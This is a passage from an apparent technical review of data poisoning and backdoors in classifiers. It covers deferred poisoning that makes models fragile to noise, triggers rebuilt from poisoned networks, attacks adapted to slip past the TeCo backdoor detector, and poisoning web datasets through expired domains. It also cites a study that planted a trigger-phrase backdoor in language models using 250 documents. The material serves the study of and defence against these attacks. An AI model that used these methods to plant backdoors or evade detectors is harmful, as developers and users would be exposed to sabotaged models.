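| Ships, Gaussian augmentation, σ = 0.25 | 0.521 / 0.059 | 85.8 / 26.8 |
| Ships, MACER, σ = 0.25 | 0.593 / 0.379 | 83.8 / 72.4 |
| Ships, SmoothAdv, σ = 0.25 | 0.504 / 0.271 | 78.8 / 55.8 |
| Digit 8, Gaussian augmentation, σ = 0.5 | 1.481 / 0.733 | 99.2 / 90.7 |
| Digit 8, SmoothAdv, σ = 0.5 | 1.408 / 1.037 | 99.2 / 93.8 |

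Mehra and colleagues summarise the effect as a reduction of more than 30% in the average radius. This is true of all their results on ships, where the reduction was 31% to 89%, but in several of the digit experiments it was only about a quarter.

In the first row, the reference model's average radius of 0.521 covers an evasion attack at 1/255, whose length is at most 0.22, but the poisoned model's 0.059 does not. The poison also made actual attacks easier. The average length of the perturbation that PGD needed to change the vote fell from 1.75 to 0.13.

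The poison is not well hidden, because clean accuracy on the target class fell in every experiment. Anyone who checked the classes separately would notice that the vote recognised only 27% of ships. The drop would be less obvious in overall accuracy, because with ten equally common classes, a 59-point loss on one lowers the overall figure by about 6 points if the other nine are unaffected. Mehra and colleagues report neither overall accuracy nor the base classifier's accuracy without noise, so it is unclear what a developer who looked only at those figures would have seen.

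The average radius shrank partly because clean accuracy fell, since a misclassified picture counts as zero. Dividing the average radius by the clean accuracy gives the average for correctly classified pictures only. For ships with Gaussian augmentation, this average fell from 0.61 to 0.22. By the two-class formula, these radii correspond to roughly 99% and 81% of noisy copies classified correctly. With MACER, the average fell from 0.71 to 0.52, and for the digit 8 with Gaussian augmentation it fell from 1.49 to 0.81. The networks had become more sensitive to noise even on the pictures they still recognised. The digit result comes closest to hidden fragility, because the radius nearly halved while clean accuracy fell by 8 points.

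As a control, Mehra and colleagues faintly overlaid other pictures on the ship pictures, within the same limit of 0.03. Training on these with Gaussian augmentation gave an average radius of 0.470 and clean accuracy of 83.2%, both only slightly below the reference. Altering the pictures therefore doesn't by itself explain the damage.

To explain how the poison works, Mehra and colleagues analysed a classifier that separates two classes by a single number. If the target class averages 0.2 and the other class 0.8, the classifier puts its boundary halfway between them, at 0.5. An attacker who shifts the target class's training points down by 0.1, away from the other class, moves the boundary to 0.45. The target class's untampered test points stay where they were, so their average distance from the boundary falls from 0.30 to 0.25. As with the hypocritical perturbation, the poison makes the training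 data easier to separate.

In this simple case the other class gains exactly the margin that the target class loses. An average over all classes could therefore stay the same while one class became much more fragile. The analysis doesn't extend to neural networks, but the PGD measurements suggest that their boundary also moved closer to the target class.

The poison also works when the attacker is wrong about the victim's training method or network depth. Images poisoned to attack Gaussian augmentation also reduced the certified radius under MACER and SmoothAdv, and images poisoned using a 20-layer ResNet reduced it for networks with 56 and 110 layers.

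Certificates remain valid after poisoning, because randomized smoothing is applied to the poisoned network itself and gives a smaller radius. A developer who certifies clean pictures class by class, and knows what radius to expect, will see the loss of robustness to noise.

That check is much harder when the attacker targets only one picture, because a developer is unlikely to have that picture in the validation set. In a smaller experiment, Mehra and colleagues chose five test pictures of birds and prepared a separate poison for each. Each poison altered 500 training pictures of birds, 1% of the dataset, by up to 0.06. The average certified radius of the five targets fell from 0.63 to 0.26.

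## Backdoored models on noisy, compressed and slightly attacked inputs

A backdoored model usually keeps near-normal accuracy on clean images, but it may be less robust to small disturbances in images without the trigger. The evidence for this comes from tests with deliberately chosen perturbations. Studies of noise and compression have mostly tested whether the trigger still works on the altered images.

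### Margins in backdoored networks

To compare them with deferred poisoning, He and colleagues planted five backdoors in VGG16 networks trained on CIFAR-10. BadNet uses a fixed patch as its trigger, the input-aware attack gives each picture its own trigger, and WaNet warps the picture slightly. The label-consistent attack keeps every label correct and disturbs the picture's original features, so that the network relies on the trigger instead. SAPA's alterations are designed to work even when the victim's training run differs from the attacker's.

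In the table, trigger success is the share of triggered images that the network assigns to the attacker's target class. The last three columns give ρ̂, the average relative size of the smallest successful perturbation, as a percentage.

| VGG16 on CIFAR-10 | Clean accuracy (%) | Trigger success (%) | ρ̂ with FGSM | ρ̂ with PGD | ρ̂ with DeepFool |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 89 | – | 1.86 | 0.94 | 1.19 |
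| BadNet | 83 | 95 | 1.51 | 0.78 | 0.80 |
| Input-aware | 84 | 87 | 1.57 | 0.84 | 0.92 |
| Label-consistent | 85 | 90 | 1.41 | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| WaNet | 84 | 58 | 2.29 | 0.78 | 0.64 |
| SAPA | 87 | 77 | 1.34 | 0.85 | 1.01 |
| Deferred poisoning | 75 | – | 0.58 | 0.50 | 0.32 |

Backdoors seem to make a model more vulnerable, though they do much less harm than deferred poisoning. In the results of He et al., fourteen of the fifteen ρ̂ values for backdoored networks are below the reference. DeepFool's perturbations shrank by 15% to 46% with backdoors, compared with 73% with deferred poisoning. He et al. nevertheless conclude that backdoors don't make a model more vulnerable, even when the trigger works very well.

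Lower clean accuracy can explain a reduction of only about 2% to 7%, a small part of the total. Ordinary differences between networks don't seem to explain the DeepFool results either, since He and colleagues' three CIFAR-10 reference networks had similar values (1.19, 1.24 and 1.21) despite their different designs. The same three networks ranged from 0.94 to 1.48 with PGD and from 1.62 to 2.84 with FGSM, so small changes in those columns mean less. However, all five backdoored networks share one reference network, and nobody has repeated the comparison with other seeds.

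WaNet is the exception, because its ρ̂ rose by 23% with FGSM. But it had the largest fall with DeepFool, and its PGD value fell by 17%. FGSM is less reliable than DeepFool, and the two also disagreed when deferred poisoning affected only a fifth of the training pictures. The WaNet backdoor worked on only 58% of triggered pictures, so this network is a poor example of a successful attack.

He et al. didn't test the backdoored networks in random noise, but the flat-boundary formula gives a rough estimate. If a typical pixel value is about 0.5, the DeepFool figures correspond to average margins of 0.33 for the reference network, 0.22 for BadNet and 0.18 for WaNet. At σ = 0.05, the predicted error is close to zero for all three. At σ = 0.10, it is 0.05% for the reference, 1.4% for BadNet and 3.8% for WaNet, compared with 19% for deferred poisoning. A backdoor may therefore shrink a network's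 margin considerably and still cause few additional errors in mild noise.

### Why the trigger might help an evasion attack

A backdoored network has learned a shortcut to one class. A small perturbation that partly imitates the trigger could push a picture along this shortcut, which would explain the smaller margins. *Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers* (2026) supports this idea by citing earlier studies in which evasion attacks on clean pictures disproportionately ended in the backdoor's target class. PGD also needs many more steps to change the label of a triggered picture than that of a clean one, and often restores the original class when it succeeds.

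*Handcrafted Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2021) found the same drift towards the target class in CIFAR-10 networks backdoored with poisoned data. It compared them with networks backdoored by editing their parameters directly. Under a ten-step PGD attack, the edited networks classified pictures 4% to 47% more accurately. Training on poisoned data therefore seems to reduce robustness more than is necessary to create a backdoor.

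However, *Pick your Poison* (Lukas and Kerschbaum, 2023) states that a backdoored network and a repaired version of it remain vulnerable to similar evasion attacks and differ mainly in their response to the real trigger. This doesn't directly contradict He and colleagues' figures, because two networks can share the same weak points and still need perturbations of different sizes. The comparison is also with a repaired network rather than a reference model.

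Real attackers would also tend to poison less data than researchers do. Lukas and Kerschbaum cite a demonstration that poisoning 400 of 400 million examples was enough to plant a backdoor in CLIP. It is uncertain whether so few examples would noticeably reduce the margin on other pictures.

### Combining poisoning with evasion

*A Tale of Evil Twins* (Pang, Ji and colleagues, 2019) studies an attacker who can both poison the model and perturb the input. The attacker tries to make the model misclassify a chosen picture with high confidence, while changing that picture as little as possible and preserving the model's answers on other pictures. To do this, the attacker alternates between using PGD to adjust the picture to fool the current model and retraining the model on ordinary data mixed with many copies of the adjusted picture.

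The experiments covered CIFAR-10, 20 ImageNet classes, and photographs of skin lesions and traffic signs. For each dataset, Pang and colleagues attacked 1,000 test pictures and assigned each a random target class. Poisoning alone could make the models classify these pictures as their target classes, with average accuracy losses of only 0.1% to 3.8% on the remaining pictures.

A tiny perturbation made the poisoning much easier to hide. On traffic signs, an attacker could avoid about half of the accuracy loss that poisoning caused on other pictures by perturbing the target picture by 5% of what an evasion attack alone would need. On skin lesions, Pang and colleagues limited each method to a fifth of its usual strength. Evasion alone then produced a confidence of about 0.25 in the wrong class and poisoning alone about 0.4, while the two combined produced more than 0.8.

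Pang and colleagues explain the saving geometrically. Poisoning has to bend the decision boundary until it reaches the chosen picture, and the bulge, which they model as a cap cut from a sphere, also captures nearby pictures. If the cap has height h in d dimensions and is shallow compared with the sphere, its volume is proportional to

h^((d+1)/2).

Moving the picture 5% of the way to the boundary lowers the cap by 5%. This reduces the cap's volume by about 10% in three dimensions and by about half in 25 dimensions, which is close to the result for traffic signs. With all 3,072 dimensions of a CIFAR-10 picture, the formula predicts that almost all of the volume would disappear, a far larger reduction than the experiments showed. The cap is therefore useful as an explanation, but not as a quantitative model of real boundaries.

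The bulge also raises the input curvature at the chosen picture. In the ImageNet experiment, a detector based on the largest eigenvalues of the Hessian recognised 63% of the poisoned cases when the attacker relied on poisoning alone, and 44% when the attacker used about a third of the usual perturbation. However, that perturbation raised the success rate of detectors that look for perturbed inputs from about 17% to about 50%, so the attacker has to balance the two risks.

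Adversarial training did not reliably remove this weakness. After Pang and colleagues retrained the skin-lesion model on attacked pictures, ordinary PGD with a budget of 0.03 succeeded less than 40% of the time, but the combined attack succeeded almost 80% of the time with a budget of 0.001. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, that smaller budget is a quarter of one brightness step. Saving the attacked picture as an ordinary image file would round the change away, so an attacker would have to feed unrounded numbers to the model.

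These results concern chosen perturbations of chosen pictures. Pang and colleagues measured the effect on other pictures by comparing the models' answers on unperturbed versions, which can't show whether the poisoned model also has smaller margins on those pictures. Their findings are therefore compatible with He and colleagues' table but don't confirm it.

### Finding a substitute for the trigger

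In *Poisoned classifiers are not only backdoored, they are fundamentally broken*, Sun, Agarwal and Kolter (2020) constructed working triggers without access to the original trigger or the training data. Their result challenges the view that a backdoor might be harmless to everyone who doesn't encounter the attacker's exact trigger.

They placed a noise-removing network in front of the poisoned classifier and classified each picture by a vote over noisy copies of it, as in randomized smoothing. They then searched for large perturbations that changed the result of the vote. Unlike perturbations found using the classifier alone, these contained visible patches of colour related to the trigger. A person picked out a suspicious patch, or just its colour, and pasted it onto other pictures as a new 30 × 30 pixel trigger.

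The table gives trigger success on classifiers that distinguish five ImageNet classes. HTBA and CLBD are backdoor attacks that keep the labels of the poisoned pictures correct.

| Trigger success (%) | BadNet | HTBA | CLBD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original trigger | 72.6 | 74.6 | 59.0 |
| Substitute found by a person | 89.2 | 82.3 | 67.9 |
| Substitute from an automatic method | 43.6 | 50.3 | 40.1 |
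| Random crop of a perturbed picture | 11.0 | 14.3 | 18.0 |

The substitutes worked better than the original triggers for all three attacks. Sun and colleagues tested them on only 200 pictures and made several per classifier, so picking the best probably exaggerates their advantage a little. But the method also worked on four collections of poisoned classifiers whose triggers the researchers had never seen, with an average success rate of 99% on the simplest collection and 82% on the most complex.

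Fifteen people with basic knowledge of machine learning inspected 50 classifiers, as a check that the result didn't depend on the researchers' expertise. The five who used the new method correctly judged whether a classifier was poisoned in 89% of cases. Their triggers succeeded 97% of the time on poisoned classifiers and 6% on clean ones.

This weakness is different from a small margin. A 30 × 30 patch covers nearly 2% of a standard ImageNet picture and is plainly visible, so these experiments don't test mild evasion attacks or random noise. They suggest, though, that something other than the exact trigger could set off a backdoor by accident. A sticker or piece of clothing in a similar colour might be enough, but Sun and colleagues pasted patches onto pictures rather than photographing real objects.

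Clean classifiers resisted the substitutes in these tests, but they can have trigger-like weaknesses too. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) searched automatically for trigger-like patterns in ImageNet networks that nobody had poisoned. In networks with a small amount of adversarial training, one search consistently found patterns that worked on more than 70% of pictures. Stronger adversarial training didn't always help. Another type of search found a pattern with 20% success in one network and one with 60% success in a network trained against larger perturbations. A working trigger therefore doesn't prove that a network was poisoned, and Sun and colleagues' clean networks may have looked safe partly because the method relied on visible patches.

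### Does robust training invite backdoors?

Weng, Lee and Wu (2020), in *On the Trade-off between Adversarial and Backdoor Robustness*, report from experiments on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet that making a network more robust to evasion attacks makes it more vulnerable to backdoors. This doesn't conflict with the small margins in He and colleagues' table, because Weng and colleagues studied how robust training affects a later backdoor, while He and colleagues measured how a backdoor affects robustness.

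Reviewers accepted the finding more readily than its explanation. One NeurIPS reviewer wrote that the experiments partly supported the finding, and another called the analysis of its causes preliminary. The meta-review proposed a narrower reading, that robust networks pick up triggers more readily when the trigger is consistent with the class, because they rely on different features from ordinary networks. A trigger is consistent with the class when the attacker puts it on pictures that really belong to the target class.

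This reading fits other experiments, which show that adversarial training makes a network discard faint features but keep bold ones, such as a patch that always accompanies one class. A trigger on wrongly labelled pictures could be harder to learn, because adversarial training also hinders memorising wrong labels.

The kind of robust training also matters. *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training against Backdoor Attacks* (2022) reports notable protection against patch triggers when the training attack moves parts of the picture around instead of changing pixel values slightly. The survey in *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly* (2024) lists several studies that observed a trade-off, but states only that models that resist certain types of evasion attack may become more vulnerable to backdoors.

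### Corruption with and without the trigger

In *Detecting Backdoors During the Inference Stage Based on Corruption Robustness Consistency*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2023) tested backdoored networks on the 15 corruption types of ImageNet-C at five severities. On pictures without the trigger, accuracy fell at a similar rate under most corruptions. On triggered pictures, the backdoor was very robust to some corruptions but failed quickly under others.

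One proposed explanation is that training teaches the network both to recognise ordinary objects and to respond to the trigger. Most corruptions gradually damage an object's many features, but because the trigger is a single shortcut, a corruption either destroys it or leaves it intact.

"A similar rate" is relative. Clean networks can also react very differently to different corruptions, as D'Amour and colleagues' ResNet-50 networks did. Liu and colleagues mainly compare clean and triggered pictures in the same backdoored network. This comparison has no reference model, so it doesn't show whether the backdoor made the network more sensitive to corruption on clean pictures.

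A detector can use this difference to identify a triggered picture when the model receives it. Liu and colleagues' detector, TeCo, applies each of 15 corruptions to the picture at five increasing levels of severity. For each corruption, it records the level at which the predicted label first changes, or 6 if it never does, and then calculates the standard deviation of the 15 results. For example, if a clean picture changes label at level 3 under seven corruptions and at level 4 under the other eight, the standard deviation is 0.5. If a triggered picture changes label at level 1 under seven corruptions and never changes under the other eight, it is 2.5. The method needs only the model's final labels, but the model may have to classify up to 75 corrupted copies of each picture.

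Liu and colleagues tested TeCo on seven backdoor attacks, five datasets and four network designs, with 10% of the training pictures poisoned. They measured AUROC, the probability that a random triggered picture gets a higher score than a random clean one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. TeCo averaged 0.94, and its lowest result was 0.68. A competing detector that looks for unusual frequencies in the picture did better on several patch triggers, but scored only 0.43 to 0.66 on WaNet's warping, where TeCo scored 0.89 to 0.99.

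These figures don't depend on the alarm threshold, but an operator has to choose one. With a fixed threshold of 1 for all attacks, TeCo classified about 79% of pictures correctly, which would make it hard to use where triggers are rare. If it were right 79% of the time both on pictures with triggers and on pictures without them, and one picture in a thousand had a trigger, it would raise about 265 false alarms for every trigger it detected.

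An attacker can also train the network to react to corruption in the same way with and without the trigger. When Liu and colleagues tried this with BadNet, TeCo's AUROC fell from 0.91 to between 0.58 and 0.67, but the attack paid for it with lower clean accuracy or much lower trigger success. SSBA, which uses a different, invisible trigger for each picture, paid much less on CIFAR-10:

| SSBA on CIFAR-10 | TeCo's AUROC | Clean accuracy (%) | Trigger success (%) |
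|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary attack | 0.87 | 92.7 | 97.2 |
| Attack adapted to TeCo | 0.59 | 89.8 | 91.7 |

Liu and colleagues stress that adapting the attack lowers performance, but many developers would accept a 3-point loss in clean accuracy. The adapted attack was less successful on two other datasets, where TeCo still reached 0.91. Similar robustness across corruption types is therefore a useful sign that an image is clean, but it doesn't guarantee it.

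### How noise, JPEG and resizing affect a trigger

The response is uneven partly because each kind of processing removes something different. Random noise moves a picture only slightly in any given direction, so it is bad at hiding a trigger, just as it is bad at pushing a picture across a decision boundary. Suppose the trigger is a 3 × 3 patch that changes 27 values of a CIFAR-10 picture by 0.5 each, which gives it a length of 2.6 as a vector. Gaussian noise with σ = 0.05 moves the picture by only about 0.05 in the trigger's direction. Even a trigger that changes every value by 2/255 has a length of 0.43, almost nine times the noise in that direction. The noise would barely affect a network that responds to the trigger roughly linearly, though real networks may be less tolerant.

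JPEG compression breaks small blocks of the picture into wave patterns and rounds the strength of each one, using coarser steps for the finer patterns. This can round a faint, fine-grained trigger to zero while a bold patch survives. Shrinking a picture averages neighbouring pixels, which cancels a pattern that alternates from one pixel to the next. A solid patch survives shrinking, but at a size the network may not have learned.

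Liu and colleagues cite earlier experiments that similarly found that some image transformations weaken a backdoor and others don't. Some triggers resist all the common transformations. *Breaking the Stealth-Potency Trade-off in Clean-Image Backdoors with Generative Trigger Optimization* (2025) describes a backdoor that uses harmless-looking image features as its trigger. JPEG compression and several other corruptions each lowered the network's clean accuracy by more than 10%, while trigger success stayed close to 100%. Compressing every incoming image as a precaution would therefore have made the model less accurate on clean images and left the backdoor in place. Without a reference model for comparison, the 10% loss is little evidence of whether the backdoor had made the network more fragile.

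### Triggers that resemble ordinary conditions

He and colleagues argue in their 2024 preprint that backdoors need very specific triggers that are rare in real life. This is true of an unusual patch, but less so of several newer triggers. Sun and colleagues list backdoors that respond to social-media filters, watermarks, blended pictures and reflections. Lukas and Kerschbaum describe Refool, which uses reflections like those on a window, and WaNet, whose slight warping could pass for lens distortion.

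Natural colour shifts could also set off a backdoor by accident. Wang, Li and Wong (2026), in *DSA*, describe triggers that shift the colours of the whole picture by the same amount and strongly resist common preprocessing. A camera's white balance or evening light can also shift all the colours of a picture, and would set off the backdoor if the shift came close enough to the trigger.

If evening light set off a model's backdoor, the model would have normal accuracy on clean images and under unrelated corruptions, but many of its errors in evening light would fall into a single class. It is hard to say how often this would happen, because the usual measure of attack success applies the attacker's own trigger to each picture and doesn't count natural conditions that set off the backdoor by accident.

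A backdoor may instead fire only rarely on natural inputs. An attacker who wants to control when it fires has a reason to avoid triggers that occur naturally, since accidental failures would draw attention to the model. Even a trigger that looks natural to a person may depend on details that real reflections or lighting rarely reproduce.

### Compressing the model instead of the picture

Unlike JPEG compression, which changes the input, model compression changes the model, usually to make it smaller or faster. Two common forms are quantization, which stores each parameter with fewer digits (for example, as one of 256 values), and pruning, which removes parts of the network.

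Some tampered models behave normally at full precision but change their behaviour after quantization. As with perturbations, rounding errors chosen by an attacker can add up to far more than random ones. Suppose a unit in the network adds up 1,000 parameters and quantization rounds each to the nearest multiple of a step s. In an ordinary model, the rounding errors mostly cancel and typically add up to about 9s. If an attacker sets every parameter just above the halfway point between two multiples, they all round up and the total error is nearly 500s.

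This attack requires precise control of the parameters, which a dishonest training firm has but someone who only supplies training data doesn't. Lukas and Kerschbaum find that attackers who can set parameters directly can plant backdoors that are harder to detect and remove than those planted through data.

Compression can also help the defender. Lukas and Kerschbaum describe fine-pruning, which removes the parts of a network that are nearly inactive on clean pictures, because a backdoor may depend on them. Either way, compression changes the network that the developer validated, so its accuracy on clean, noisy and attacked pictures needs to be measured again.

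## What hidden fragility means for deployed classifiers

An attacker who plants a backdoor still has to get the trigger into the model's input. Hidden fragility could do harm without a trigger, because ordinary noise or a crude evasion attack might be enough to cause errors. Four claims support treating it as a security problem. Three mainly concern natural corruption: the attacker needs no trigger or access to the deployed model, the failures look like accidents, and one disturbance can make many units fail together. The fourth is that a weak attacker can succeed with a smaller deliberate perturbation.

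### No trigger and no access to the deployed model

In NIST's 2025 catalogue, Vassilev and colleagues describe backdoors as the only attacks in the literature that require control of both the training and test data. Deferred poisoning requires control of only the training data if natural noise then causes the errors. Experiments by He and colleagues support this for random noise, since their poisoned networks lost more accuracy than the reference networks even though no one attacked the test pictures.

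An attacker who relies on natural noise to make a poisoned classifier fail doesn't need access to the deployed model, but can't choose which picture it gets wrong, when, or what the wrong answer is. Such an attack would be useless to a burglar who needs a camera to miss one face on one night, but it might suit someone who wants a rival's product to perform badly. Targeted poisoning also works without access to the deployed model and gives the attacker much more control, though only over pictures chosen in advance.

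An attacker who plans to exploit the fragility with an evasion attack needs access to the inputs, which removes most of the poisoning's advantage over a backdoor.

### Failures that look like accidents

Under Gaussian noise, the reference VGG16 misclassified 20% of the CIFAR-10 test pictures and the poisoned one misclassified 55%. If the poisoned network misclassified every picture that the reference network did, then 20 of every 55 errors, or 36%, would have happened without the poison. On the same assumption, the share for ResNet-18 is 68%. An investigator therefore can't tell from a single misclassified picture whether poisoning caused the error.

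Failures are easier to judge in bulk. On 100 noisy pictures, the reference VGG16 would make about 20 errors, give or take 4, and the poisoned one about 55, give or take 5. An operator who knew the reference figure would notice the difference. This would prove that the model was fragile but not that it was poisoned, since poor training settings or a different network design can also produce a large gap.

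The altered training pictures would be better evidence of tampering, but pictures also change for innocent reasons. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) studied LAION-400M, a list of about 400 million captioned web images. Five months after its release, 175 million of the images no longer closely matched the originals. The researchers checked a few thousand of the websites and found nothing malicious. A supplier accused of changing pictures by 3/255 could also blame image compression, but would find it harder to explain why every network trained on those pictures became fragile.

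### Many units failing together

He et al. tested individual networks, so the claim about many units is an inference. Every camera that runs the same model has the same weaknesses, and fog can cover a whole city at once. Sharing weaknesses concentrates the errors without increasing their average number. Suppose fog occurs on 5% of days and poisoning adds 20 percentage points to the error rate in fog. Over a year the error rate rises by 1 point, but all the extra errors fall on about 18 days and affect every camera in the fog.

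Shared weaknesses also make backups less useful. Suppose two cameras watch the same road sign and each misreads it 20% of the time in noisy conditions. If their errors are independent, both are wrong 4% of the time. If they run the same model and fail on the same pictures, both are wrong up to 20% of the time. If each camera's error rate is 55%, these figures rise to about 30% and 55%. A backup with a different network design might not help much, because deferred poisoning also worked on designs that the attacker hadn't used to prepare the poisoned pictures. Training the backup on data from another source would be safer.

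Clean models can fail together too. In the experiments by D'Amour and colleagues, clean networks for diagnosing eye disease differed most on pictures from an unfamiliar type of camera. Poisoning matters here only if it adds to the loss under conditions that many units share, and the evidence that it does is indirect. The experiments by He and colleagues used random noise that roughly imitates outdoor conditions, but did not test fog or a new camera. Under Rayleigh noise, which can imitate atmospheric scattering, the excess loss was 18 to 24 points, but a change in overall brightness may have caused part of it. Under Poisson noise, which imitates poor light, the excess loss was only 6 to 10 points, which could be an ordinary difference between training seeds.

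### Smaller changes for weaker attackers

The evidence about weak attackers is stronger. With a budget of 1/255, the single-step FGSM attack made the reference VGG16 misclassify about 27% of the CIFAR-10 images it had classified correctly, and the poisoned VGG16 about 81%. The figures were 26% and 68% for ResNet-18, and 26% and 60% for ResNet-50. Poisoning therefore made this weak attack two to three times as likely to succeed.

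However, the attackers in these tests, though limited to small perturbations and little computation, could use the model's gradient, which an outsider normally can't see. FGSM, PGD and DeepFool all rely on it. NIST also describes attackers who can only submit inputs and observe the answers, but He and colleagues report no evasion attacks of that kind. A poisoner who kept the altered dataset could train a copy of the victim's model and attack the copy instead, but it is unclear how well perturbations this small would then work on the victim's model.

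A smaller change is also of limited use to an attacker. A change of one brightness step would be lost if the picture were printed and photographed, so the attacker would have to alter the image between the camera and the model. An attacker with that access could usually change it by 3/255 without anyone noticing. The smaller change is most useful when software checks the inputs for signs of an attack.

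### Ordinary models are already easy to attack

The main objection to the security argument is that untampered models already fail under strong attacks. NIST mentions chosen perturbations that made autonomous vehicles swerve into oncoming lanes and classifiers mistake stop signs for speed limit signs. The ordinary CIFAR-10 network that Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues tested had 0% accuracy under PGD at 8/255, so poisoning could not have lowered it further. An attacker who can see the model's gradient and perturb inputs by that much has little reason to poison the training data.

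This objection holds for capable attackers and ordinarily trained models, which narrows the threat considerably. Added fragility matters most where the reference model still has accuracy to lose. VGG16 kept 80% accuracy under Gaussian noise and 65% under FGSM at 1/255, so poisoning could do real damage in both cases.

Natural noise needs no attacker, so it can affect far more pictures than an evasion attack. Suppose an evasion attack targets one picture in a million and always succeeds, while 1% of pictures are noisy and poisoning adds 20 percentage points to the error rate on those. In a million pictures, poisoning then causes 2,000 extra errors and the evasion attack causes one. That one error could still do more harm than the other 2,000, because the attacker would choose a picture that matters.

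The objection is also weaker for models built to be robust. The stability attack of Tao and colleagues made adversarially trained networks easier to fool with perturbations of size 8/255, so poisoning helps even a capable attacker against these networks.

### How much data each kind of poisoning needs

In the partial-poisoning experiment by He and colleagues, deferred poisoning did no consistent harm when it covered 20% of the training pictures but had a clear effect at 40%. Attackers with narrower aims need to poison far less data.

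Carlini and colleagues found a cheap way to insert a small amount of poisoned data. Many large image datasets are lists of web addresses and captions, and each user downloads the pictures separately. Some of the domains expire after the list is published, and anyone who buys one can send different pictures to everybody who downloads the dataset later. For $60 a year, an attacker could have controlled at least 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 images. The captions stay fixed, but that would not hinder deferred poisoning, which keeps the correct labels.

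To test the possible damage, the researchers altered 1,000 images in their own copy of the dataset and trained a CLIP model on it. They tried to make the model misclassify one chosen picture and succeeded in 60% of cases.

The success of a targeted poisoning attack can vary greatly between target pictures. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?*, attacked 100 CIFAR-10 pictures of aeroplanes, using each of the nine other classes as the intended wrong answer. The average success rate was 79%. Of the 900 combinations of picture and wrong class, 59% succeeded in every trial, but 17% succeeded in fewer than 40% of trials. The attacker knew the victim's network design and training method, and Xu and colleagues note that such attacks work much worse without that knowledge.

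The smallest poisoned share of training data comes from work on language models. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters on text that included 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents. The attack was meant to make the models produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. It failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, although the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

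| Aim of the poisoning | Tampered data | Share of training data |
|---|---|---|
| Backdoor in a language model with 13 billion parameters (Souly and colleagues) | 250 documents | 0.00016% of the text |
| One chosen picture, CLIP (Carlini and colleagues) | 1,000 images | 0.00025% |
| One chosen picture, ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 (Xu and colleagues) | 500 pictures | 1% |
| General fragility, VGG16 on CIFAR-10 (He and colleagues) | 20,000 pictures | 40% |

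These amounts worked, but they aren't exact minimums, and the models and measures of success differ. The gap is still too large for those differences to matter much.

A likely reason is that clean documents don't contain the trigger phrase, so they don't counteract what the model learns from the poisoned ones. Fragility is about how the model responds to small changes in every picture, and each clean picture helps the model learn a normal response. If this is right, more clean data would dilute deferred poisoning even though it barely dilutes a backdoor. The result of Souly and colleagues therefore gives no reason to expect that 250 altered pictures could make a large classifier fragile in general.

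### Who could alter that much data

Computing power is not the main obstacle to poisoning a large training set. He et al. needed about 30 hours to poison TinyImageNet, which has 100,000 training pictures. At that rate, poisoning ImageNet's 1.28 million training pictures would take 16 days, though probably longer because they are larger.

Access to enough data is much harder to get. Carlini and colleagues examined 13 web-based datasets and found that between 0.09% and 6.48% of the data in each was on expired domains, including 0.71% for LAION-400M. Even an attacker who bought every available domain would control far less than 40% of a dataset.

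A dishonest dataset supplier, who controls every picture, fits the requirements best. The supplier could also limit the loss of clean accuracy to 2 or 3 points by altering only 40% to 60% of the pictures, at least for VGG16 on CIFAR-10. An employee or intruder who could change the supplier's files would have the same opportunity. Souly and colleagues mention a similar risk for language models, because developers often get fine-tuning data from outside contractors, whom an attacker could infiltrate. They add that researchers have studied the practicality of this route less than that of tampering with the public web.

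An outside firm that trains the model could make it fragile without poisoning the data, by changing the training code or choosing settings that have that effect. A customer who later inspected the training pictures would find nothing wrong with them and would struggle to tell sabotage from incompetence.

Poisoning a shared pre-training set would affect the most models. During six months of monitoring, Carlini and colleagues counted more than 800 dataset downloads that they could have poisoned. But outsiders control too little of these datasets for deferred poisoning, so the attacker would probably have to be a maintainer or someone who hosts a complete copy. The fragility would also have to survive fine-tuning on the developer's own data. Tests by He and colleagues covered only the opposite order, in which a network was pretrained on clean pictures and then trained on poisoned ones. That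 network became almost as fragile as one trained on poisoned pictures without pretraining.

Carlini and colleagues also looked for signs that someone had already used expired domains to poison a dataset. They searched for websites whose owner and pictures had both changed. They found one in a dataset of 3 million images, a site that a domain trader had bought and filled with advertisements, and none in LAION-400M. They knew of no real attack on a web-scale dataset. Their search is more than three years old and covered only expired domains, and its test of visual similarity could have missed changes as faint as 3/255. There is little basis for estimating how often people attempt such attacks.

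### How overall accuracy hides a failing class

An attacker who wants to damage only one class may need a much smaller share of the dataset. In *Poisoned Acoustics*, Dahme (2025) trained a small convolutional network to recognise six types of vehicle from spectrograms, which show how a sound's frequencies change over time. The spectrograms came from about 9,600 recordings of single vehicles at road junctions in Melbourne. When he changed the labels of 48 truck recordings to "car", the network classified 95.7% of the test trucks as cars, while its overall accuracy stayed at 87.6%.

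These failures occurred on clean recordings, without noise or an evasion attack, so they are not an example of hidden fragility. They matter here because the same averaging can hide a class that has become fragile. If βᵢ is the share of test examples in class i and aᵢ is the accuracy on that class, then

overall accuracy = β₁a₁ + β₂a₂ + … + βₖaₖ.

Trucks made up 2.7% of the recordings, so misclassifying every truck would lower overall accuracy by at most 2.7 points. Cars made up 84.4%, and a program that always answered "car" would have scored only about 3 points less than the trained network. Measuring accuracy separately for each class would have revealed the problem.

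The same limit applies to tests with noise. If poisoning made a classifier lose an extra 60 points of accuracy in noise on trucks alone, its overall accuracy would fall by an extra 1.6 points, which is well within the ordinary variation between training seeds.

An attacker also needs less poison to target a rare class. The 48 changed labels were 0.5% of all the recordings but about 26% of the truck recordings used for training. If deferred poisoning had to cover 40% of a class as rare as trucks, it would alter about 1% of the dataset. He and colleagues didn't test this, but Mehra and colleagues altered only the pictures of ships in their attack on certified radii, and the network became less robust on ships.

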